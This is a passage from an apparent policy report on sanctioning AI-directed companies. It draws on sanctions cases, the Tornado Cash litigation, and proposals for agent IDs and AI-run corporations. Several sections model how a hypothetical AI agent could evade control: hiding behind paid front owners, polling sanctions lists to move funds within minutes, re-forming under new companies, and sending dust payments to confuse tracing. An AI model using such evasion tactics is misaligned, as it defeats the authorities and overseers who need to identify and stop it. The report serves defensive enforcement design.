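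A7 denied working with Iran or terrorist groups and said its payment services were uninterrupted, according to PJ Media's *U.S. Targets A7 Network Over Alleged Role in Iran Sanctions Evasion* (2026). The claim about its services is believable because the Treasury had already listed A7's core company and two subsidiaries in August 2025, and the network was still operating more than a year later.

The 50 percent rule helps explain why. FinCEN says that A7 formed some of its subagents, bought others and only partnered with the rest. The August 2025 listing automatically covered any subagent in which A7 held at least half the shares. It did not cover partners that A7 paid for services but did not own, and a bank checking their share registers would not have found A7 among the shareholders.

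On 1 October 2026 OFAC therefore listed the whole network as a criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed to ban transfers involving any foreign company the network controls. The proposal was open for comment until 4 November. In practice, banks could apply the ban only to the subagents FinCEN had identified, so somebody would still have to find the partners one at a time.

### Workers behind borrowed names

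North Korea uses people in much the way A7 uses companies. Its computer workers take remote jobs at foreign firms under other people's names, and most of their pay goes to the government. CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers* reported in March 2026 that American officials put the 2024 proceeds at nearly $800 million.

The North Korean workers need someone with an American address to receive the laptop that an employer sends a new hire and keep it running. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that such helpers solve "physical, financial, and legal" problems that the workers cannot easily overcome from abroad. The FBI says the North Koreans also pay Americans to sit job interviews and appear on camera, and target people under financial stress.

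In October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of two American men accused of helping workers earn about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. That is only about $43,000 per employer, which may be one reason the scheme lasted six years. In September the FBI had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department did not say whether the arrests and searches were connected (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Much of the indictment concerns a shell company whose owner prosecutors did not charge.

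One employer hired a worker in August 2025 to work on its sales data, caught him in ten days and dismissed him because his logins kept coming from China, according to The Hacker News' *OFAC Sanctions DPRK IT Worker Network Funding WMD Programs* (2026). His conduct at work gave him away after his papers had been good enough to get him the job. Companies see such conduct before the police do, and an FBI official said in dpa-AFX's *187 Computer Devices Used By NKorean IT Workers Seized* that cooperation with private firms was central to the Texas operation.

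The Treasury lists the people who run the scheme and handle its money. Listing the names on the job applications would be useless, because most of them belong to other people. In March 2026 it listed a man who had probably let a sanctioned North Korean use his identity to open bank accounts, according to The Korea Herald's *US sanctions 6 individuals, 2 entities*. In October it listed ten more people and one company. One of those people, a Russian, had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*.

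An AI agent trying to do business without revealing itself would also face CrowdStrike's three problems: it cannot receive a parcel, pass a bank's identity check or sign a lease. It could pay somebody to do all three, and the people willing to help would probably be much the same.

### A company that software directs

Under current law an AI system cannot own shares, but it could direct a company. The human director might carry out whatever instructions the system sends. The system might control the company's accounts, or it might pay the staff and suppliers and so decide who works and on what.

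Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that existing American company law could make such an arrangement formal. A person sets up a limited liability company and becomes its only member, or owner. She writes an operating agreement that binds the company to act on the decisions of a piece of software, puts money into the company, and then resigns. The company still exists, can own property and sue, and is still bound by the agreement to follow the software.

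The last step is doubtful because the model statute that many American states have adopted dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the founder could write the agreement to avoid this, or could set up two companies that own each other. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that a company without members could not continue this way.

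An authority does not need to settle that dispute, because an AI could direct a company without relying on an unusual reading of the law. The founder could remain the owner and never interfere, and the software would make the same decisions.

Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's legal argument, and it alarmed him. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he warned that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the largest advantage over companies whose managers can go to prison. A company also gives software a name it can trade under without revealing that it is software. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop this because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for their fees.

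LoPucki's argument about prison is less convincing for sanctions, which take away money instead of liberty. A company with no human controller still needs a bank or a cloud provider, and an authority can order either to stop serving it. His point about registration is stronger, because even a rule requiring every company to disclose its owners before registering would identify only the founder, who may have stopped following what the company does years ago.

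### Four questions about control

An investigator who suspects that an AI agent is directing a company can ask who holds the keys, who can stop the agent, who receives the gains, and whether the human ever overrules it. OFAC uses similar signs to identify sham transfers. Both approaches depend on records that an investigator can obtain.

Keys are the passwords and cryptographic codes that let somebody log in to the company's accounts or approve a payment. Almost any useful business agent holds some of them, so finding the agent's login proves little. Finding out who could take the keys back is more useful. A bank will normally reset access for the account holder in its records, so a human who passes the bank's check can recover the account whatever the agent does. Nobody can reset access to a digital wallet whose only key is on the agent's server.

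Several parties may be able to stop the agent. The cloud company can switch off the machine and the vendor can close the account, but neither runs the freight business. The investigator is looking for someone who could stop the agent because it was losing money or upsetting customers, and who would know how.

Who gains from a front is often the best evidence of who controls it. The North Korean government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what its workers earn, which is stronger evidence of whom they work for than any contract. A company that an AI directs for its own ends might pay no profit to anyone and spend its income on more computing time. But an ambitious young company does the same, so the investigator would need accounts covering a long period and should look for benefits that are not called profit, such as loans and the use of a jet.

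It is easy to count how often a human has overruled the agent, but interpreting the count requires an estimate of how often an independent owner would have done so. Suppose an independent owner would refuse a share *p* of the payments that the agent proposes. The chance that she refuses none of *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 60% after 50 payments and under 2% after 400, so a human who has approved all 400 is probably not exercising any judgment. But if the payments are so routine that a careful owner would refuse only one in a thousand, she would still have a 67% chance of approving all 400. It may be more revealing to check what the human did with the few payments that any owner would have questioned, such as one that emptied the account.

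An authority can also test whether the human controls the agent by ordering the human to stop it. If the agent stops, the human had that power, and the authority has achieved part of its aim. If the agent carries on, or somebody replaces the human within days, the human was not in control. But the order would warn a hidden party to move its money, so the authority would have to freeze the accounts first or at the same time.

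### A paid signatory and a passive owner

Suppose the freight broker's only shareholder and director is an unemployed man who answered an advertisement. He receives $500 a month and signs documents that arrive by email. The company takes in $40,000 a month, and he has never asked where it goes.

Imagine a different broker whose owner set up an agent two years ago to run a business she knew well. She receives all the profit, about $6,000 a month. She has the administrator's password but has not logged in since the first week.

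| Question | Paid signatory | Passive owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | The agent uses them, and he could recover the bank login if he thought to ask | The agent uses them, and she has the administrator's password |
| Who can stop the agent? | He does not know where it runs | She can cancel the server contract |
| Who receives the gains? | He gets $500 of $40,000 in monthly income | She gets all the profit |
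| Has the human ever overruled it? | Never, in 400 payments | Never, in 400 payments |

The first three answers suggest that the woman is in charge of her company and the man is not. The share register alone would not show this difference, because it implies that both humans control their companies completely, and nor would the last row of the table, which implies that neither does.

Existing law is enough to deal with a passive owner. She is a named person with property, she profits from the agent, and she can stop it with one phone call. If an authority writes to her, it may learn that she did not know her agent was breaking into other companies' systems, and she may stop it the same day. If she refuses, the authority can add her to the sanctions list, and the 50 percent rule then automatically covers her company.

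The signatory is a harder case because the four answers show only that he is a front, not that an AI is behind him. The man who placed the advertisement may be a smuggler who uses the agent as a tool, and the records of A7 and North Korea contain many such people. An investigator should therefore assume that there is a hidden human, and follow the server bills and the rest of the $40,000 until they lead to one. The company is likely to be serving the agent's own goals only if nobody else holds the keys, could stop the agent or receives the money, and even then a human may be too well hidden to find.

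If the search finds nobody, the 50 percent rule cannot be used to block the company. American sanctions orders usually define a person as an individual or an entity such as a company, trust or group. An AI system is neither, so it cannot be a blocked owner under the rule. The authority would have to list the company by name, citing the control test.

Such a listing can go out of date quickly, because the agent or whoever is behind it could hire another signatory and register another company. OFAC describes a company that continued the same business under a new name with new nominal owners after it was sanctioned for drug trafficking. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would add the term "successor entity" to an existing measure against Huione, a Cambodian financial group. An authority could write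 a similar clause for an AI-directed company, treating a new company as its successor if it used the same keys, servers and customer records. Using the same model should not be enough, since unrelated businesses would use it too.

The authority could also list the signatory himself. That would cover every other company in which he holds half the shares, and he may well have lent his name to many. But he is poor and may not understand what he signed. A listing would hurt him far more than the party that hired him, which could easily replace him by placing another advertisement.

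### How vendors look behind the customer

Vendors have begun to apply their own ownership tests. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations controlled through ownership by companies from regions where it does not sell, such as China, regardless of where the organisations operate. The rule expressly includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. A joint venture exactly half owned by companies based in China would not meet that threshold, but the broader wording on control might still cover it.

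A rule like this depends on what customers disclose. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. The people who opened those accounts would not have disclosed a Chinese parent company.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for an ordinary business customer. Patterns across the accounts exposed them. According to Anthropic, some of them shared payment methods and sent similar requests in a coordinated rhythm, and technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at one of the companies. Anthropic was describing its competitors, and it did not publish the logs behind its conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution. Looking for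 links between accounts is still a sensible method, and it resembles how banks and investigators found A7's subagents through their associations.

Closing a whole group of accounts can also harm people who weren't involved in the copying. Anthropic described one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers broke Anthropic's terms by buying access this way, but most were presumably not copying anything. A vendor that shares the accounts with an authority would need to separate these customers from the copiers before anyone drew up a sanctions listing.

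The same method could help with the freight agent. If it came back to its old vendor through a new company with a new signatory, the ownership form would show an unfamiliar name, but the payment card, the server address and the notes the agent loads at the start of each job might all match the old ones.

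## Freezing assets when the owner is unknown

If the authority can trace who is behind the freight broker only as far as a paid signatory, it still knows of some property, such as a bank balance, a few cryptocurrency addresses or a rented server. It can list these assets without naming an owner. Whoever or whatever directs the agent then loses the use of them, whether that is a smuggler, a company or no person at all. Governments already treat ships and intercepted money in roughly this way and have begun to do something similar with cryptocurrency.

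### Ships and their numbers

A tanker can change its name, flag and owner, but it keeps the seven-digit number assigned by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Sanctioned tankers can still be traced by that number (gCaptain, *Sanctioned Russian Tankers Mostly Sit Idle Months After Designations*).

The European Union uses ship listings mainly against Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers that carry Russian oil while hiding their ownership or movements. A listed ship may not enter EU ports or receive services from EU firms, according to Offshore Energy. The EU can impose these bans without knowing who owns the ship. On 16 November 2026 it listed 113 people and companies, including businesspeople who owned or managed ships already on its list (FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues and Shadow Fleet Support Network* (2026)).

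The EU list grew from 79 ships in late 2024 to 342 in May 2025, as Schuler (2025) reports in *EU’s Largest-Ever Dark Fleet Sanctions Package Still Leaves Major Gaps*. By July 2026 it had 673, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The US Treasury added well over 300 ships to its own list in 2025. That count excludes ships it blocks only because listed persons own at least half of them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

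Governments' sanctions lists overlap poorly. KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) counted 862 shadow vessels that had carried Russian oil since the start of 2023. By June 2026, 583 of them were on the list of at least one of six governments or blocs. The EU had listed 548 and Britain 550, but the United States only 227. A ship listed by one authority can often still trade where another has not listed it.

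A listing can still do a lot of damage. When OFAC named 155 tankers in one action, 60 of them flew Panama's flag, and Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, expected Panama to strike them from its register within about two weeks. According to gCaptain, most sanctioned Russian tankers were idle months after their listing.

Some owners have responded by taking the number of a ship that no longer exists. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) found the numbers of 46 scrapped tankers in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. RUSI's *Russian ‘zombie’ tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026) describes a tanker under American sanctions that sailed through the Channel in January 2026 while broadcasting the number of a scrapped or deregistered vessel.

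The trick works because port officials usually see only the ship's transmitter signal and papers, not its hull. An invented number would appear in no register, so the owner uses one that belonged to a real ship. Anyone who checks the demolition records will find that this ship was scrapped years ago, which is presumably how researchers could count the cases. The 46 cases are few compared with the hundreds of listed tankers, although the count includes only detected frauds. The number is still a good identifier as long as somebody checks that it belongs to the ship using it.

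### Wallets, and who can freeze them

A cryptocurrency address resembles an account number on a public ledger, called a blockchain. Anyone can see the transfers in and out of most addresses, but the ledger doesn't record the owner's name. Whoever has the matching secret key can spend the funds at that address.

On 1 July 2026 OFAC published 134 cryptocurrency addresses of ISIS-K, the Afghan and Pakistani affiliate of Islamic State. Of these, 131 were on the Tron blockchain and three were on Monero. Tether, which issues a token worth one US dollar, froze its tokens at all 131 Tron addresses. Unchained's *Tether Freezes Over 130 Tron Wallets Tied to Terror Group* explains that no one could freeze the other three.

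The difference is who runs the token. Tether's dollar token is a *stablecoin*, meaning its issuer promises to keep its value fixed to an ordinary currency. A program on the blockchain records how many tokens each address has, and Tether kept the power to block an address in that program. The owner of a blocked address still has the key, but the program rejects every transfer. Monero has no issuer. Many independent computers maintain its ledger and accept any payment that carries a valid signature, and nobody can order an exception. Bitcoin works the same way in this respect. Tether can block only its own tokens, so it could not have blocked any bitcoin or other coins that ISIS-K held.

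The Tron addresses had received more than $1.4 million in donations since 2023 and sent out over $880,000, according to a Chainalysis report that Kim (2026) cites in *US Treasury Sanctions 134 ISIS-K Wallets, Tether Freezes 131 on Tron*. If nothing else came in, only about $500,000 was left to freeze.

Nobody can spend from a wallet address without its key, so an address can't be impersonated the way a tanker can when another ship uses its number. But a program can create a new address in a fraction of a second for free, while a new tanker costs millions. A group that lives on donations at least has to tell its donors about the change. ISIS-K had been advertising for Monero donations in its magazine since late 2023, according to TRM Labs' *OFAC Sanctions 134 ISKP Cryptocurrency Addresses Tied to USD 2 Million*. The freight agent, however, could print a different address on every invoice,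 and its customers would hardly notice.

American wallet listings also still depend on a named owner. Nominis' *OFAC Sanctions 134 ISIS-K Wallets* (2026) points out that ISIS-K was already on the sanctions list when OFAC added the wallet addresses as identifiers. Steptoe's *OFAC Sanctions And Digital Assets* (2026) explains that Americans must block any wallet in which a listed party has an interest, whether or not OFAC has published its address. Publishing the address helps them find the wallet. If an agent's owner is unknown, OFAC would first need a party to list. It could list the broker's company and include the agent's known addresses in that entry.

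The authority must also find out whether the address belongs to an exchange, a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for customers. An exchange may keep thousands of people's coins at one address. If the agent's money is there, the authority should ask the exchange to freeze only the account holding that money, not the whole address.

### Suing the money

A freeze doesn't change who owns the property. To take ownership, a government can sue the property itself, which is known as an action *in rem*. In *United States v. $9,781,900.00 of Funds*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the defendant is a sum of money that someone had wired from the United Arab Emirates to Serbia through a bank in New York. The bank blocked the money on the grounds that the intended recipient was a front for a sanctioned entity. The government then asked the court for forfeiture,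 which would transfer ownership of the money to the government.

In an action of this kind, the government files a complaint that describes the property and links it to an offence. It notifies anyone it knows to have an interest in the property and publishes a notice for everyone else. Anyone who wants the property back must file a claim by a deadline, stating their identity and interest under penalty of perjury. If someone files a claim, the government must prove that the property was more likely than not connected with the offence, and even then an innocent owner can win. The court can award the property to the government by default if no one files.

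This procedure fits the freight agent's case well. The authority would have to show that a balance came from selling the rival's stolen prices, but not who directed the agent. A hidden party would have to file a claim under oath or lose the money. An AI system could not file a claim in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person. The signatory could, but he would have to explain how he came to own the balance while earning $500 a month.

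The court needs practical control of the assets it awards. With stablecoins, the issuer can cancel the frozen tokens and issue the same number to the government. With bitcoin or Monero, someone has to hand over the private key or the police have to find it. Otherwise, the judgment transfers legal ownership, but the government can't move the coins.

Failure to contest a freeze is also weak evidence of guilt, because an honest small customer with $300 frozen may decide that a lawyer would cost more than that.

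### Tornado Cash

In 2022, American officials tested the limits of listing things by sanctioning Tornado Cash, a piece of software that nobody could switch off. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who paid whom. A user deposits, for example, 100 ether (Ethereum's own coin) and receives a secret code, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone can connect the two transfers if she is the only user, but if a thousand people have deposited the same amount, an observer can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal.

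The developers of such programs, called *smart contracts*, can keep the power to change them, as Tether did with its token, or give it up for good. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers gave it up for at least twenty contracts, including the pools that hold the deposits, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. A group of token holders could still vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

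OFAC listed Tornado Cash's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address on 8 August 2022. Three months later it replaced that entry with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised by its token holders. OFAC acted mainly because of North Korea. According to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, the mixer had helped to launder more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. OFAC never claimed that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

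Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury Department. One had used it to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him, and another wanted privacy after a stranger linked his transactions to his home address. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024. Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) starts from the wording of the emergency powers law of 1977, which lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. The mixer's pools did not qualify because nobody could keep anyone out of them.

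OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature" and services, so the government argued that the programs were both. The court answered that a contract needs two parties, and these programs had no one on the other side. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. The court also said the programs were not a service, because a service takes human effort, and saw them instead as tools that people use.

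The opinion also points out that the listing had not stopped the North Korean hackers it was aimed at, because the pools kept running and they could still use them. Meanwhile, innocent people could receive money from a listed address, because the blockchain does not let a recipient refuse a transfer. A hostile agent could exploit this by sending a few cents to thousands of strangers, so that a search for its contacts would turn up all of them.

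OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that OFAC presented this as its own decision after reviewing "novel legal and policy issues". In April a judge still ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it (MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025)).

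### Software that nobody owns

Under this ruling, the United States cannot freeze software that no one owns or controls, however much harm people do with it. The court acknowledged this gap and left it to Congress to fill. The ruling gives AI agents less protection than it gives the pool contracts. Ethereum's many independent computers run those contracts for anyone who pays a fee, whereas an AI agent needs a particular machine. Somebody owns that machine and can unplug it, so the agent, like the vending machine, is within reach of a freeze.

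Open-weight models partly resemble the pools, because once the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them or keep strangers from using them. But the developer may still hold a copyright, and every copy is on somebody's disk. An authority would probably do better to freeze the disk or the server than to argue about who owns the weights.

The ruling would matter more for an agent's money. Suppose the agent's founder puts $100,000 of ether into a contract that pays a cloud company every month and that nobody can alter. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, OFAC could not block the contract itself. It could block the ether, which a person can own, but only if it showed that some foreign person still had an interest in it. The simplest remedy is to order the cloud company to end the service, which would leave the contract in place but with no one accepting its payments.

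The judges expressly did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could list or whether it had an "interest" in the pools, though the trial court had found both. They also did not decide what happens to contracts that somebody can still change. The law firm BCLP thinks the ruling may not help organisations that keep some control over their software (BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*). According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, the Treasury asked after the appeal for a judgment limited to the permanent contracts because it considered the other questions open.

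The important question for AI is whether people who fund an agent and steer it through votes form an entity. If they do, an authority could list the group without naming any member, but that would not cover an agent with no people behind it. In *Van Loon*, one appeals court interpreted one American statute, so a European authority working under different wording could reach a different result.

### What an agent has to lose

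The freight agent depends on money and computing power, and different companies can cut off each. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small agent that has prepared no replacement.

| Asset | Who can freeze it | How quickly the agent can move or replace it | Who else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The bank | Transfers take seconds to days, a new account days or weeks | Staff, creditors, customers owed refunds |
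| Stablecoins | The issuer, or an exchange holding them | Seconds to minutes | Few people at a private address, many at an exchange's |
| Bitcoin, ether, Monero | An exchange holding them, or else only someone with the key | Minutes to an hour | The same |
| Prepaid model access | The vendor | Usually not transferable, but a new account takes minutes | Other projects on the account |
| Cloud contract | The cloud company | Minutes to hours if the agent has a backup | Anyone whose website or data is on the server |
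| Owned chips | Police with a court order | Days to move, weeks or months to replace in bulk | Customers who rent time on them |
| Electricity supply | The utility, or the landlord of the data centre | Days or longer, apart from generators | Everyone on the same circuit |

The bank balance is usually the best asset to freeze first. The bank knows which account is the broker's, and opening a replacement requires another identity check. How much the freeze harms others depends on the business. A broker with ten employees would miss payroll, while the paid signatory's company may have nobody to pay except him.

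Prepaid credit for model access is easy to freeze, but the balance is usually small because customers can add a little at a time. Closing the account hurts the owner mainly by interrupting the agent's work. The cloud contract is more useful to the authority because the server may hold the agent's notes and keys.

Owned chips are the hardest of these assets to hide once somebody has found them. A freeze on paper does little, because the machine will keep computing until someone seals the room or takes it away. A list of chip serial numbers could help stop resale, but if inspectors read the number from a remote report instead of from the chip, an operator could use the tanker owners' trick and report the number of a scrapped chip.

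Cutting the electricity is the least targeted measure, because a utility supplies a whole building and cannot tell one server from another. If the agent runs on a laptop in a flat, the neighbours could lose power too. In a shared data centre, the landlord can switch off a single rack, so the landlord is a much better choice than the utility.

Cutting off only an agent's computing power achieves little while the agent can pay for more. Suppose it has $30,000 in the bank, $10,000 in stablecoins and $2,000 in bitcoin, and needs a server that costs $20 an hour. If the cloud company closes its account but the authority freezes none of its money, the agent can rent another server within the hour and run it for 2,100 hours, or almost three months. If the bank and the stablecoin issuer also freeze its funds, the remaining bitcoin pays for 100 hours, or about four days. The agent may earn more in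 that time, and a hidden backer may send more, but it would have to rebuild its business without a bank, and the authority would have a new payment to trace. A deposit lodged in advance by the operator would be even easier to seize, since the agent could not move it.

### Freeze first, publish after

Publishing an address on a sanctions list warns its owner to move the funds before they are frozen. In the ISIS-K case, Kim reports that Tether froze the tokens hours after OFAC published the list. In April 2026, Tether froze the funds first. It announced that it had frozen about $344 million at two addresses, and the Treasury then sanctioned the Iran-linked wallets (TokenPost's *US Treasury Sanctions Iran-Linked Crypto Wallets, $344 Million Frozen With Tether Support*). The larger sum does not prove that freezing first works better, because Iran had far more to freeze, but an owner with that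 much money would have had good reason to watch the list.

Haitian officers had months to move their money, but an AI agent can watch the sanctions list continuously and move its tokens within minutes. Suppose an agent checks the list once an hour and needs one minute to move its tokens. If the issuer freezes them ten minutes after the list is published, the agent escapes only if it checks within the first nine minutes, a 15% chance. If the issuer takes 31 minutes, the chance rises to 50%, and after 61 minutes escape is certain. An agent that checks every minute would almost always escape even the ten-minute freeze.

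The first freeze can warn the agent that more will follow. If the bank acts and the agent's next payment fails minutes later, the agent may conclude that its stablecoins are next. The authority should therefore prepare the bank, the stablecoin issuer, the vendors and the cloud company in secret and have them act at the same minute. If they can't, it makes sense to start with the assets that can be moved fastest and leave the chips for last.

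Bitcoin and Monero need a different approach because no issuer can freeze them. If the key is on the rented server, the cloud company can copy the disk without telling the customer and then stop the machine. The agent can no longer sign a transfer from that server, and investigators may find the key in the copy. Copying comes first because stopping the machine beforehand could lose the key. The plan fails if the agent encrypted the key or left another copy of it elsewhere.

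The authority has to publish the freeze soon afterwards. It has secretly approached only a few of the companies that might do business with the agent, and the rest will act only on a public list. An honest owner also needs the notice, because until it appears she may know only that her payments are failing.

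## Making agents identifiable before they act

So far the authority has pursued the freight agent only after the break-in, relying on logs, luck and companies willing to help. Its work would have been easier if the agent had carried an identifier like a tanker's number from the start. Researchers have proposed that an agent could carry an ID, sign its purchases so that they can be traced to an owner, or work through a registered company whose money an authority can take.

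### What an agent ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving each instance an ID made up of an identifier (a unique string) and a set of attributes. The attributes describe the instance's record, such as earlier incidents, or give its safety-test results, instructions or memory. An ID can also name the instance that started this one and any instances this one has started. It is most like an aircraft's tail number, which leads to one plane's maintenance history even if hundreds of others share its design.

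Websites already issue access tokens to software that logs in, but each token works at only one service. As Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a token can't connect what an agent did at a bank with what it did at a travel site, or connect a copy with the agent that made it. IDs could do both. If the freight agent's first instance had an ID, the IDs of the seventeen copies would each list it as their ancestor, and an investigator who had one copy's ID could find the rest. The hired model at the second vendor would appear in the same family tree if the first vendor passed the ID along and the second kept it. The tree falls short of thick identity because it shows which instance started which, but not which instances share a goal.

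An instance is still too short-lived to put on a sanctions list. Under the 2024 definition, a user creates a new instance just by asking a chatbot to regenerate a reply. An authority would find the link to a person or company more useful. The 2025 paper calls this link identity binding, in which someone checks a legal identity and attaches it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it to investigators, much as internet providers do with their subscribers' names. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, would still have to trust the intermediary.

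### Stolen, forged and missing IDs

An attacker can alter an ID in transit, forge one in a respected issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a signature made with the issuer's private key, which anyone can check with the matching public key, prevents forgery. Attaching a genuine ID to a different instance is harder to prevent, because the ID has to be tied to one instance's outputs and rejected when it appears with another's. Standards for labelling the origin of digital content offer a way to do this.

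None of this helps once somebody steals the private key. The thief's agent would pass every check, and an authority that listed the ID would sanction the victim rather than the thief.

A genuine ID can also carry a worthless certificate. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, probably because a dubious site gains more from a certificate than a reputable one does. Dubious operators of AI agents would have the same motive to seek certification.

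The easiest way for an agent to evade an ID system is to show no ID. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended that services keep admitting instances without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how fast they could act. That is reasonable for an experiment, but an agent trying to avoid identification will accept slower service. A site that deals only with agents could refuse those without IDs. An ordinary online shop can't easily do this, because it can't reliably tell an agent from a human customer or an ordinary program, and ordinary programs have no IDs.

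The 2025 paper suggests giving agents a reason to identify themselves by offering them a separate interface with simpler pages and higher rate limits. This incentive weakens as agents get better at using the pages built for people.

### Following a $100 purchase

An ID identifies an agent, while a signed delegation records what the agent may do and who allowed it. Arbel and colleagues describe a system in which a company's managing AI holds a master key and issues limited passes, called tokens, to the instances that work for it. A token can restrict the kind of action, the amount and the time. In their example, a home assistant lets one of its copies authorise purchases of up to $100.

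In the freight business, the manager might give instance 3 a token to spend up to $500 in total on data for the company until Friday. Instance 3 then gives instance 12 a narrower token that allows one purchase of up to $100 of road-toll data until noon tomorrow. Instance 12 orders $100 worth. The seller's computer checks the signatures on the order and on each token, and confirms that neither token allows more than the one above it. It looks up the company's public key in a register and sends the data. An order for $101 would fail because it exceeds instance 12's limit.

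A month later the police learn that a gang used the toll data to choose which lorries to rob. Using the seller's record, they trace the order to instance 12's token, then to instance 3's token, the master key, the company and its owner. They can do this without a vendor's logs, even though both instances ended weeks ago.

If all seventeen copies hold $100 tokens, they can spend $1,700 between them, and if the limit applies to each purchase, they can spend that much again an hour later. Somebody has to keep a running total of what the copies spend together. A signature shows only which key approved an order, so the chain may lead to the owner of a stolen key rather than the person who used it.

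A more serious gap is that the chain covers only actions for which somebody asked to see a token, and the instance that broke into the rival's booking system showed no token to anyone. Arbel and colleagues write that investigators of unauthorised network access could examine the signatures, but an intruder would leave signatures on what it had to buy for the attack, such as a server or access to a model, and not on the network it entered. An authority that had traced the attack to a server could then follow the payment for that server.

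Most of the technology is old. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for tokens of limited scope and duration in 2012 and one for cancelling them in 2013. Payment companies began to build similar checks for AI agents in 2025. In April, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which requires agents to register before they pay. In September, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, under which a customer signs a mandate that can set price and time limits for purchases the agent makes in her absence. In October, Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant check an agent's signature before serving it.

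A payment network that approves agents can also expel them, which would be a quick private sanction. But expulsion would affect only purchases through that network, and a seller who accepts stablecoins does not need the network.

### A company run by AIs

The *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, would put these pieces into one legal form, a company that humans own and AIs run. The owners' names go on record when the company forms, and a sale takes effect only once it is publicly recorded, as with land. An AI manager holds the master key. The company owns the money and the contracts for computing power in its own name, and it can sue and be sued. Arbel and colleagues would identify each A-corp by an arbitrary number, like a passport's, because names are easy to confuse.

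Anything signed with the company's key would count as the company's act. The company could not argue in court that a rogue copy had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise such a copy. Owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but courts could pursue their personal assets if the company had too little capital or existed to hide fraud.

The company is an attractive target for a sanctions officer because it remains the same after every instance in it has been replaced, its number is hard to change, and it has assets to freeze. The manager would see the loss in the accounts and could work out the cause. If officials could also suspend the key, every bank and supplier that checked the register would reject the company's next order.

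None of this would work unless companies joined, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough of them to volunteer. Money launderers prefer partners who don't check identities, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its registration. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to register and businesses to verify them, and a business that failed to do so would share liability. A lighter version would start with finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Under either version, someone could still stay hidden by paying another person to be the owner on record.

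### Whether a shared purse produces shared goals

The A-corp is also meant to settle which AIs belong together. Arbel and colleagues argue that the AIs will sort themselves, so no outsider needs to decide. Every AI needs money and computing time to pursue its goals. An AI that controls these resources will therefore give full access only to AIs that share its goals.

They illustrate this with two copies of one model. One has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and holds the key to the company's money, and the other has instructions to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first can't be sure how far the second would go to get its way, so it starts by granting a small permission, such as comparing the prices of cars to the airport, and grants more if all goes well. The second accepts because it can do nothing without the money. If the first misjudges its partner, the two will race to spend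 the money on their own projects until the company runs out and fails, so the companies that survive will be those whose managers agree.

The first half of the argument is plausible where the keyholder expects to need the account for a long time. But many instances finish within the hour and lose nothing if a partner empties the account next week. The keyholder must also be able to recognise a partner's goals. Arbel and colleagues concede that AIs may not know even their own goals, and they rely on selection to correct the mistakes.

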